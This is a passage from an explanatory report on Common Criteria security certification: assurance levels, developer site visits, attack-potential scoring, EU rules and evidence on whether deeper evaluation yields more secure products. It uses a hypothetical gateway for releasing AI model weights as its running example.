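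The effort of a formal proof also explains why the standard says that EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". In the gateway example, the vendor checks each property against each action, so three properties and four actions make 12 checks. If the vendor includes the web console, software updates and remote support, it might have 40 properties and 250 actions, which make 10,000 checks. These numbers are invented. Software tools can do much of the work, but someone still has to describe each action correctly first. A vendor that wants EAL7 has a strong reason to draw a small boundary around the target of evaluation, and its buyers then get excellent evidence about only a small piece of equipment.

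Even at EAL7, the proof does not cover the code. The standard requires a formal specification and a formal high-level design, but only a semi-formal version of the more detailed description of the modules. The vendor maps the code to the design and tests it, but both checks could in principle miss a programmer's mistake.

### Inspecting the vendor's offices

From EAL3, evaluators also examine the site where the vendor develops the product, because a good design doesn't prevent an employee from adding a secret account to the finished software. This makes the product evaluation partly an evaluation of the vendor's organisation. ALC_DVS.1 covers the site's security measures, and ALC_CMC.3 covers control over who may change the product's files.

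In guidance on the edition before the 2022 one, France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2022) explains that evaluators must visit the site to verify ALC_CMC.3 and the higher components in that family. It also quotes instructions from still older versions, which required evaluators to check whether the vendor was using its change-control system as its plan described, using its delivery procedures, and applying its security measures.

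An evaluator visiting the gateway's vendor might pick ten recent code changes and ask to see who approved each one. She might also watch an engineer try to submit a change without approval, then check whether her visitor's badge opens the room with the build server, which turns source code into the finished program. Because the visit covers a single day, she would rely on records for the rest of the year.

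The requirements are less clear about how good development security must be than about whether it is in use. ALC_DVS.1, which applies from EAL3 to EAL5, is titled "Identification of security measures". Only ALC_DVS.2, which applies from EAL6, addresses whether those measures are sufficient. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) notes that the evaluation methodology describes what to examine at a site but sets no minimum, so one laboratory could accept a site that another would reject. The document supplies a common minimum, with sections on topics such as incident reporting and business continuity.

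National schemes have added their own rules. The revision list in ANSSI's *Visite de l'environnement de développement*, a later version of the French guidance, shows that the agency adopted minimum site requirements in 2015 and addressed the compulsory participation of its certification staff in site visits in 2016. These staff give the certification body some first-hand knowledge of the site, so it doesn't rely entirely on a laboratory paid by the vendor.

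Sweden's certification body tried new procedures during the coronavirus pandemic, found that they worked very well, and later changed how it oversees site visits. *New procedures for site visit oversight and testing oversight*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency (FMV), still requires the evaluator to perform a site visit, but refers her to rules on auditing with information and communication technology. Video can save her a long journey, especially when a vendor has offices on several continents, but the vendor can more easily control what she sees if one of its employees is holding the camera.

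A vendor with four products from the same office may not need four site visits. *ALC Reuse and Evaluation of Sites* (2026), a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, traced the separate certification of sites back to 2007 and presented updated rules for CC:2022, under which a site's own evaluation can be used in evaluating products made there. Evaluators of later products then rely partly on what a colleague saw on an earlier date, and the site may have changed since, for example if the build server was moved.

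According to the standard, these visits are meant to give confidence that nobody will tamper with the product under evaluation during its development, so the evaluator has little reason to inspect the vendor's customer database or payroll system. A successful visit is evidence about how the company protects the gateway's code, not about the company's overall security.

### The gateway at three levels

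Suppose version 3.2 of the gateway has a hidden bug. After an engineer approves a transfer, the software checks the destination, then reads it again a few thousandths of a second later to send the file. An outsider who controls a server in the cluster can swap the address between the two reads. The weights then go to him, even though the check succeeded.

**At EAL1** the evaluator has the appliance, the manual and a list of requirements. She confirms that one account can't both request and approve a transfer, and that the gateway locks an account after three wrong passwords. She finds no reports of known weaknesses. She may also try changing the destination just as a colleague approves a transfer, but she could easily miss a gap this short in fifty attempts. She knows that the gateway on sale behaves as the manual describes in the cases she tried. She has no design documents or code that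 would show her that the software reads the destination twice.

**At EAL4** she can see which module checks the destination and which one sends the file. If the subset of code she analyses includes both, as it probably would because a sensible evaluator would start with the part that releases the weights, she can spot the second reading and write a test that pauses the program between the two steps. In the test, the file goes to the wrong address, so version 3.2 fails. Her visit to the vendor also gives her some evidence that the code she examined is the code in the box and that no single engineer can quietly change it.

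**At EAL7** the evaluator would probably be looking at a different product, because version 3.2 was not built for formal proof. The vendor would have to redesign it around a small core that does little besides approve and send transfers. She would then learn that, in the vendor's formal model of the product, no sequence of actions can send weights to an address that nobody approved.

This exposes the bug only if the vendor's model treats checking and sending as two separate actions. The proof then fails, because someone can edit the destination between them. If the model combines them into a single action, the proof succeeds even though the real program still has the gap. The evaluator may also notice the bug when she compares the model with the specification, follows the mapping from design to code, or repeats all the vendor's tests. She also attacks the gateway with the skill and resources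 of an attacker in the highest band. An EAL7 evaluation is therefore much more likely to find the bug than an EAL1 evaluation, but it is not guaranteed to.

At every level from EAL3 up, the evaluator visits the gateway's vendor, not the AI developer that buys the gateway. Even at EAL7, the evaluation does not cover the AI developer's cluster.

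## How do evaluators rate the attacker that a product can resist?

The AVA_VAN number in a certificate, from AVA_VAN.1 at EAL1 to AVA_VAN.5 at EAL6 and EAL7, shows how capable an attacker the evaluator assumed. The evaluator looks for weaknesses in the product, tries to exploit them, and scores the effort that each successful attack takes. The product fails if any successful attack takes too little effort. The evaluator's instructions and the scoring table are in the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO publishes as ISO/IEC 18045.

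### Searching, guessing and attacking

The evaluator first checks that the gateway on her bench is version 3.2, installed as the manual instructs. Her test network must also match the parts of the environment that affect the result. For example, she would have to respect the assumption that the gateway is the only way out of the cluster, but she could ignore a rule about staff clearances.

She then searches public sources for known weaknesses in the product and others like it. For AVA_VAN.1 she might read mailing lists and security forums. From AVA_VAN.3, under the methodology, she should also cover conference papers and university theses. She can't plan the whole search in advance, because one lead often leads to another, but she has to record what she did. The results also go out of date quickly. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) asks for a fresh search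 of public databases if 30 days or more pass between the last search and the completion of the evaluation's final paperwork.

At AVA_VAN.1 she tests what this search turned up, plus anything she happened to notice during the rest of the evaluation. From AVA_VAN.2 she also studies the vendor's design documents and forms hypotheses about flaws. The methodology gives her five headings to think through:

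- Bypassing means getting around a control, perhaps through a support function that the manual never mentions.
- Tampering means changing the product's behaviour or switching off one of its protections.
- A direct attack takes on the control itself, for example by guessing passwords.
- Monitoring means working out secrets from signals the product gives off, such as its power consumption.
- Misuse covers manuals and settings that leave the product insecure without the user noticing.

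The evaluator reads the evidence more systematically at higher AVA_VAN levels. At AVA_VAN.2, she can let her experience guide what she examines. At AVA_VAN.3, she also has a subset of the source code and examines "areas of concern", such as an interface so complicated that it probably contains mistakes, even if its description met every requirement. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, she has to plan beforehand what she will examine and how, and the plan has to cover all the design evidence.

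She ranks the hypotheses by how likely each flaw is to exist, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give the attacker. She can drop any that the product's environment rules out, as long as she records why. If the gateway's security target specifies that the appliance is kept in a locked room, she may drop every attack that involves opening the case. A buyer who keeps the gateway in an open-plan office gets no assurance about those attacks.

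For the remaining hypotheses, the evaluator designs penetration tests and records the steps in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them. She may also improvise further tests. If a suspected flaw turns out not to exist, she has to find out whether the error was in her analysis or in the vendor's documents, because errors in the documents could undermine other parts of the evaluation.

Finally, the evaluator sorts the weaknesses she has found. The product fails if an attacker of the chosen strength could exploit one of them. A weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit is a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still be certified even though the laboratory knows about it. The evaluator doesn't have to look for residual vulnerabilities, but the methodology requires her to report any she finds. In Sweden, FMV asks only for those that an attacker one band stronger could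 exploit, on the grounds that evaluators typically don't notice flaws that need a far stronger attacker.

### The scoring table

The evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. These are the values in the 2022 methodology:

| Factor | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Total time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
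| Expertise | General technical skill | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | How closely the vendor guards the information the attacker needs | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | How much access to the product, or how many samples of it, the attacker needs | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
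| Equipment | Hardware, software and other tools | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying protocols and knows how to devise new attacks. A vendor shares "restricted" information with partners under a non-disclosure agreement. Particular teams at the vendor hold "sensitive" information, and only a few individuals know "critical" information. "Easy" access means less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and "difficult" access means at least a month or at least a hundred samples.

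The total places the attack in a band:

| Total | Attacker needed | A product with this flaw can still meet | It fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | Nothing | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 | Nothing |

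AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require a product to resist the same strength of attacker. At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also has the design documents and so has a better chance of finding an attack.

The scale also caps the points an attack can score for the time it takes. An attack by an unskilled person with public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer scores 19, which counts as Moderate, whether it takes seven months or ten years.

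Evaluators assign no points for the attacker's motivation. According to the methodology, a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the skills and tools he needs, so the vendor should take motivation into account earlier, when it decides which AVA_VAN component to aim for.

### One attack on the gateway

Suppose the evaluator finds a flaw that lets an outsider who controls a server in the cluster redirect an approved transfer. This is Threat 2 in the gateway's security target. She scores the attack as follows:

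| Factor | Her finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | A design document that partners receive under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | A few hours of access | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

The attack requires an Enhanced-Basic attacker, so version 3.2 can still pass at AVA_VAN.2, which EAL2 and EAL3 use, with the flaw recorded as a residual vulnerability. But it fails at AVA_VAN.3, so the vendor can't get EAL4 until it fixes the flaw.

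If the evaluator decides that the attack takes an expert, expertise rises from 3 points to 6 and the total rises to 14. That is Moderate, so the same gateway with the same flaw passes at AVA_VAN.3. If instead a partner posts the design document online, knowledge falls to 0 and the total falls to 8. That is Basic, so the gateway fails at every level.

The evaluator can only score attacks she has thought of. A pass at AVA_VAN.5 means any attack she found to work scored at least 25 points, but she may have missed one that would score lower.

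### "Substantial" and "high" in the European Union

The EU's common certification scheme, EUCC, grades products by the same AVA_VAN levels. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate is at assurance level "substantial" if it covers AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and "high" if it covers AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The vendor has to explain how buyers will use the product and what the risks are, and the certification body checks whether the level suits that use and those risks. Vendors may not assess their own products at either level.

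The "high" assurance level starts at AVA_VAN.3, which a product passes if every successful attack the evaluator finds scores at least 14 points. An attack scores exactly 14 if it requires a month of work (4 points), an expert (6), a restricted design document (3), less than a day of access (1) and an ordinary computer (0). A product vulnerable to this attack may therefore carry a "high" certificate. In the scoring table, however, "high" describes attacks worth 20 to 24 points. Buyers can avoid the confusion by checking the AVA_VAN number, which the EUCC label must show beside the level.

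The European Commission calls these grades assurance levels, but they also measure something closer to a security level. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, a higher number means both that the evaluator searched more thoroughly for vulnerabilities and that the product resisted a stronger attacker. A buyer can't tell from the number alone how a product would have scored if the evaluator had searched more thoroughly while assuming the same attacker.

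AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 are open to smart cards and similar devices, and to products covered by certain protection profiles. They are also open to hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, whose protection depends heavily on a physical casing. Any other product needs the national authority's approval as an exceptional case. Our gateway enforces its approval rule in software, so AVA_VAN.3 is probably the highest level its vendor could reach.

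### How reliable is a score?

According to the Common Criteria methodology, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and some technologies may need different ones. EU evaluators have more specific guidance for two groups of products. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) adapts the general method using evaluation experience and industry advice, and includes examples of how to rate the removal of a chip's packaging. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) does the same for the second group. The gateway is in neither group, so its evaluator would start from the general table.

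Evaluators have a good deal of freedom in assigning points. If a factor falls near the edge of a range, they can pick an intermediate value. They often estimate what an attack would take instead of carrying it out in full. They also have to judge such things as whether a person who could do this is "proficient" or an "expert". That choice makes a difference of three points, which is enough to decide whether the gateway's vendor gets EAL4.

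Even the methodology's worked example is hard to reproduce. In it, a system uses numeric passcodes of four to six digits. If a user picks a four-digit code, the rules leave 5,026 possibilities. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs on average 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. This attack is scored at 1 point and classed as below Basic in the example, although Basic starts at 0 in the band table. The 42 hours alone are worth 1 point, and the "easy" access mentioned in the example should add another. The error doesn't affect the result here because the passcodes fail either way, but an extra point would change the verdict on an attack that scores 13.

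Adding up points attack by attack can also make a product look stronger than it is. Two flaws might each need a Moderate attacker, but exploiting the first may make the second much easier to exploit. The methodology warns evaluators about such combinations but gives no formula for them. The table also leaves out luck, so an evaluator who thinks an attack depends on an unlikely coincidence has to argue for a different rating in words.

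### When skill becomes cheap

The score reflects how difficult an attack was when the evaluator rated it. Much of the elapsed time may go on finding the flaw and working out how to exploit it, and once someone publishes that work, others don't have to repeat it. According to the methodology, other people may also create and freely distribute attack tools that require little expertise. With such a tool, a layman could carry out in an afternoon an attack that first took an expert two months.

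An AI system with strong cyber abilities could have a similar effect before anyone publishes anything. Take a different flaw in the gateway, which the evaluator rated at 17 points and accepted as residual at AVA_VAN.3. The attackers' savings below are invented, and the points come from the scoring table:

| Situation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
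| At certification: an expert needs two months | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 17 | Moderate |
| With AI, the expert needs a week | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| With AI, a proficient attacker needs a week | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | Basic |
| The same, but few people can get access to the AI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 15 | Moderate |

The last row depends on how the evaluator classifies the AI system. The definitions of equipment don't mention AI, but "standard" equipment is readily available, and "bespoke" equipment includes very sophisticated software and tools whose distribution is restricted. A model that anyone can rent would be standard, and one that its developer offers only to a few approved users is arguably bespoke. On that reading, the gateway would go from passing at AVA_VAN.3 to failing at every level when the developer released the model to the public.

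AI could lower the attack scores of some products much more than others. If a program's design is public and anyone can reach it over the internet from an ordinary computer, an attack on it can earn points only for time and expertise. An attack that takes an expert six months scores 23, which is High, but it would score 0 if an AI system let a layman do the work in a day. An attack on a smart card might need sensitive design information (7 points), more than a hundred cards (10) and bespoke laboratory equipment (7). Those add up to 24 points before counting time or expertise, and AI doesn't provide the cards. It might help an attacker work out part of the design, though. The methodology accepts that the factors can partly replace one another, so making expertise easier to get could also reduce the points for knowledge of the design.

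It is harder to establish how many points today's models should take off. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release, but evaluators can't convert a model's success rate on hacking exercises directly into points, because the scoring table requires the time that a particular attack takes a person of a particular skill. A more useful experiment would give proficient people an AI system and a product that already has a certificate, then compare their times with those of unaided experts. Without such figures, evaluators have to guess how much to deduct. Deducting nothing is also a guess, and probably the worse one when anyone can rent the model. Evaluators can at least use the same models in their own search, which may turn up attacks they would have missed.

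The EU scheme has a procedure for reassessing an unchanged product when threats change. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the parts that the change may affect, above all the vulnerability analysis. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one that runs for longer. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

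The same regulation introduced the two revised ENISA documents on attack potential. The European Commission said it updated its list of such documents because of changes in technology, the threat landscape, industry practice and international standards, and it did not single out AI. The revised documents apply to evaluations and re-assessments that begin after the change took effect, so an older certificate keeps its old scores until its next re-assessment.

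An EUCC certificate can last five years, or longer with the national authority's approval. The vendor can ask for a new vulnerability assessment during that time, but has little commercial reason to while the certificate is valid. The certification body can also start a review for "other justified reasons", but the rules on re-assessment don't define how much the threat has to change before anyone must act.

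The vendor also does the first scoring when a new flaw is found. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, it analyses the flaw's impact and, where applicable, calculates the attack potential. It must report to the certification body or the national authority only if the analysis shows the product probably no longer conforms to its certificate. For a product certified at AVA_VAN.3, if the flaw scores 13, the vendor must report it and propose a remedy, or lose the certificate if there is none. If it scores 14, the flaw is residual, and the vendor may need only to monitor it. The certification body needs a reason before it can ask the vendor for information about a flaw.

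## Have more deeply evaluated products proved more secure?

A Common Criteria evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and higher levels cost more. If the extra depth works, products evaluated at higher levels should have fewer or milder flaws. A clean experiment would randomly assign 200 similar products, half to evaluation at EAL2 and half to evaluation at EAL4, then give equally skilled attackers a year with each product. Vendors are unlikely to agree to that, so researchers have to compare certificates with the flaws that people happened to find and publish.

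### Matching certificates with published flaws

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) checked the whole public catalogue of certified products, which then held 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, against records of known flaws. Its software downloaded the security targets and certification reports, extracted each product's EAL and assurance components, and then looked for the product in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government record that gives most known flaws a severity score from 0 to 10.

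The two catalogues don't share product numbers, so the software had to match vendors, versions and similar names. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were right. The software found a counterpart for only 684 certificates, or 13%, and 362 of those had at least one published flaw. Those 362 make up 7% of the whole catalogue and 53% of the matched certificates. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many certified products have flaws. The first counts every unmatched product as free of flaws, and the second is probably too high because a product is more likely to get a database entry once someone has reported a flaw in it.

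About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public on that date, but this figure may overstate the problem, because some vendors had probably fixed the flaw in the certified version and the database often doesn't record such fixes.

To compare levels, the researchers counted the flaws published while each certificate was valid. They left out smart cards and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means that products with a higher level tended to have fewer flaws, or milder ones. These are some of the results:

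| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Evaluator's own tests (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Specification of functions (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Control over changes to the product's files (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
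| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL barely predicted how many flaws people would find in it. Products with higher EALs tended to have less severe flaws, and this link is statistically significant. Janovsky and colleagues call it strong, but a rank correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. The correlation also covers only products with at least one known flaw, because the others have no severity to average.

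Vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluator attacks the product, correlated no more strongly with security here than control over changes, which the evaluator checks largely through records and a site visit. Vendors mostly buy these components in packages, and a vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL4 gets more of both, so the correlations can't separate their effects or show that checking records works as well as attacking the product.

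### Hidden flaws and curious researchers

The number of flaws published for a product depends on how many it has and how hard people look for them. Suppose a desktop operating system evaluated at EAL4 has 100 hidden flaws and an encryption box evaluated at EAL2 has 300. Thousands of researchers own the operating system and find half of its flaws. Hardly anyone outside a few ministries can buy the box, so researchers find only 1% of its flaws. The public record then shows 50 flaws at EAL4 and three at EAL2, although the box has three times as many flaws as the operating system. If the levels were swapped, the same difference in scrutiny would make deeper evaluation look very effective.

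The type of product also affects the severity scores. The usual scoring system rates a flaw as less severe if the attacker needs physical access to the device. Hardware that protects keys is often evaluated at a high assurance level, and attackers often need physical access to it, so its flaws may score low whether or not the evaluation improved its security.

Smart cards are the biggest gap in the evidence. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that they account for 72% of active certificates at EAL4 and above. But their makers rarely report flaws through the national database, and the 2023 study found only two distinct flaws for the category, affecting 23 certificates. The researchers therefore excluded smart cards, so the correlations leave out most of the products that laboratories examine most deeply.

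The positive numbers for flaw remediation may have a similar explanation. A vendor that promises to handle reports of flaws probably receives and publishes more of them. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they did not pursue this.

The matching also ignores the boundary of the evaluation. A flaw in the gateway's remote support function counts against the gateway even though the laboratory never examined that function. Janovsky and colleagues defend this by arguing that users expect a certificate to cover the product they bought. They mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that nobody could connect a malicious device to the local network. A buyer might reasonably have wanted the laboratory to test the camera against such a device.

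In the one available comparison with uncertified software, the most common types of mistake in certified products, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer or failing to check input, are also among the most common in open-source projects. Certification hasn't obviously eliminated any of them. Overall, the statistics fit a modest benefit from deeper evaluation about as well as they fit no benefit.

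### ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK

The database has so little on security chips that the best evidence comes from individual failures. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in an Infineon software library that created encryption keys on smart cards and other devices. The flaw left some of those keys weak enough to break. Chips certified in 2012 already included the library, so the flaw was present for at least five years before it was disclosed. According to Janovsky and colleagues, 77 other certified products relied on a single affected chip, directly or through another component, and chips reused that widely generally have certificates at EAL5+ or higher. Their 2023 software linked 16 certificates to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those.

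The certificates for two of the chips listed the library by its version number as an optional part of the product. The flaw therefore seems to have been within the scope of the evaluation, and the evaluators missed it.

Even with the certificates, buyers had trouble finding out whether ROCA affected them. An Austrian provider's incident report, sent to every EU country in June 2017, named two products and a company that had built on the chip, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the card.

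Trusted platform modules (TPMs) guard a computer's encryption keys. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered secret signing keys by timing these modules from the outside, without design documents or code. The STMicroelectronics module they broke was certified at EAL4+, according to their announcement, quoted in *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (Unangst, 2019). The certificate they cited dated from 2018. They told the makers in February 2019, as The Hacker News (2019) reported, and went public that November, so the module had been certified with the flaw for roughly a year. They named one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

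Here too, the evaluation missed a flaw that the security claim covered. The researchers commented that certification testing may miss even attacks that evaluators "explicitly" checked for. A reader's comment in Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019) traces timing attacks back to 1996, so the idea was not new. STMicroelectronics replied in *Information on ECDSA signature generation* that other defences in a computer might block the attack, and it released certified updates. The product family has stayed in the scheme, and Collart's *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI* (2026) sets out the security target for newer firmware.

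EUCLEAK is the most awkward case for the highest levels. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab showed that someone with physical access could copy a YubiKey, a small login device, because of a weakness in another Infineon library. *EUCLEAK* notes that Infineon had advertised the chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+, and estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. A reader's comment under a post by Schneier (2024) quotes Roche's count of about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for everything else. Those evaluations included the vulnerable part of the library, so laboratories missed this flaw inside the claim too.

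If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. Either the chance per evaluation was far below 5%, or the evaluations weren't independent. It is very plausible that they weren't independent, because evaluators follow the same guidance and often reuse earlier results for a component that already has a certificate. A library that has passed 80 evaluations may therefore have had much less scrutiny than 80 independent evaluations would have provided.

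heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that affected products meet the criteria only with updated software, and that Germany's certification body, the BSI, issued three new certificates for updated TPMs. This makes it harder to defend the old verdicts by arguing that the attack, which takes expensive equipment, custom software and a lot of skill, is beyond even a High attacker and so doesn't rule out a pass at AVA_VAN.5. The BSI also found that German identity cards were not vulnerable. The security company NCC Group later set out to reproduce the attack, and Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, writes that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe.

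The IBM 4758, an older device for protecting encryption keys, was the first product to receive the top rating under FIPS 140, a separate American scheme. Anderson and Fuloria recount in *Certification and Evaluation* that Anderson and other researchers extracted keys from it by attacking its software. The evaluators had made no mistake about the hardware, but most of IBM's customers didn't know that the rating covered only the hardware.

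ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK are well known because they were severe, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They do show that a top assurance level doesn't guarantee a chip free of practical flaws, and that one missed flaw can spread widely when other vendors build on the chip. Janovsky and colleagues found that 23% of all smart cards with a valid certificate in November 2023 relied on ten components.

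### Paperwork and friendly laboratories

Critics of the Common Criteria have long complained that vendors pass evaluations by writing documents. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the American scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). The National Security Agency and NIST had set up the scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), in 1997. GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies and spoke to vendors, laboratories and officials.

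It found that nobody had measured whether the evaluations worked. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which the vendors had fixed, but their contracts with vendors required them to keep this information secret, and NIAP had not collected it. Vendors needed about six months on average to produce the documentation required before testing could begin. One laboratory had found mistakes in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

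Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the versions on the list were not the latest. An agency could therefore have to choose between an old version that a laboratory had examined and a new one with more recent fixes.

Anderson and Fuloria attributed the weakness to incentives in 2009. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and GAO counted ten accredited laboratories in the United States alone. Vendors can therefore pick the most lenient one, and a laboratory that raises more objections than its competitors risks losing customers. National authorities license the laboratories to prevent this, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later came to light in products it had passed.

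Their example involves digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that a French proposal was insecure. The French wrote a protection profile to suit their own industry and hired an English laboratory to evaluate it. The British government could then either accept the result or publicly dispute the work of a laboratory it had licensed, and it chose to accept.

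Payment terminals show what can happen when the evaluation report is also kept private. British banks called their terminals "Common Criteria Evaluated", and the protection profile required that tampering with one cost at least $25,000. Researchers including Anderson easily tampered with the two most common models. The banks' trade association had kept the evaluation results and the laboratory's name confidential. GCHQ, which oversaw British evaluation laboratories, disclaimed responsibility because the terminals had been evaluated but never certified.

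Critics picked these cases, and one of the critics had broken some of the products himself. Still, the incentive they describe is real, and it matters for the depth of evaluations as well as their honesty. Anderson and Fuloria argue that a certificate is a useful signal only if a good vendor can get it more cheaply than a bad one. A document review may not meet this condition, since a careless vendor can hire a consultant to write excellent documents for about what a careful vendor pays. A thorough penetration test costs the careless vendor more, because the vendor has to fix what the evaluator finds.

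### The flaws that never become public

Public data on certified products make evaluation look less effective than it is. If an evaluator finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it before release, customers never hear of it. The flaws in the national database are mostly ones that evaluators missed or weren't asked to look for.

The hidden benefit could be large. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that vendors made two or three fixes per evaluation on average. The scheme had 127 evaluated products at the time, so if that average is right, vendors had made roughly 250 to 380 fixes. All four vendors that GAO asked confirmed that evaluation had uncovered flaws in their products or documentation. Six of the seven vendors it visited said the process had improved how they develop software, which could also help products that are never evaluated.

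These figures come from people with an interest in the scheme, and GAO could not check them against laboratory records. A vendor can also receive its certificate without fixing every flaw, by removing the affected function from the evaluation while keeping it in the product.

Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to certified products after someone had found a flaw in them. In one, the vendor changed the manual so that users would keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate came out. In several others, the vendor said the flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product and gave its reasons in a document that is not public.

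Adam Shostack, a security specialist, writes on his blog that products don't fail under the scheme, because a vendor can keep correcting its submission in private until it passes. Only the final report is public, so buyers also can't see how many attempts a product needed. They would learn a lot from knowing that one firewall passed at the first attempt and its rival at the sixth.

Laboratories could settle much of this argument by publishing the total number of flaws they find at each level, without naming products. Suppose evaluators at EAL2 found three flaws per product, and outsiders later found six more in the same functions. The evaluations would have caught a third of the known flaws. If evaluators at EAL4 found eight and outsiders later found two more, the share would be 80%, and buyers would have a good reason to pay for the higher level. Keeping these figures secret protects vendors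 from embarrassment, but it also deprives the scheme of the evidence that could best defend it. In 2006, GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting figures on flaws and fixes.

Without such figures, defenders of the scheme tend to argue that the alternatives are worse. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to call it the worst evaluation scheme apart from all the others. He was summing up the work of Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on product evaluations for a vendor. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between EAL2 and EAL4.

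### Why the United States gave up levels

NIAP later stopped offering evaluations by EAL. A vendor seeking an American evaluation must now show that its product conforms exactly to an approved protection profile, and each profile comes with tests the evaluator must carry out. The profile for web browsers, which *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) uses as an example, includes requirements on handling cookies securely, deleting browsing data and isolating the part of the program that displays web pages.

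Under the old system, two laboratories could test the same claim with very different attacks. NIAP wanted results that a second laboratory could repeat. A prescribed test for a web browser might have the evaluator visit a list of sites, delete the browsing data and search the disk for what is left. Any competent laboratory should get the same result, so a vendor gains less by shopping around among laboratories. Vendors also have fewer design documents to write, which shortens the wait that agencies had complained about.

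Evaluating products only against approved profiles limits the depth of American evaluations. The profile for network devices, for instance, requires only AVA_VAN.1, at which the evaluator doesn't have to study the design for weaknesses. She would carry out every prescribed test correctly on the gateway with the hidden gap between checking a destination and sending the file, and probably miss the bug. A vendor with an unusually strong product can't ask for a deeper American evaluation to prove it, and a product of a type that no approved profile covers can't get an American evaluation at all.

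Prescribed tests also go out of date. Anderson and Fuloria describe high-security locks that passed a standard test of how long they could resist picking. Burglars could open most of them quickly by "bumping", which uses a cut-down key and a soft hammer, but the standard didn't cover that technique. Vendors had in effect written the standard around attacks they could already stop. When a new attack appears, a test for it can be added to a profile, and every product evaluated afterwards will have to pass it. Until then, a vendor has little reason to defend against attacks the profile doesn't cover.

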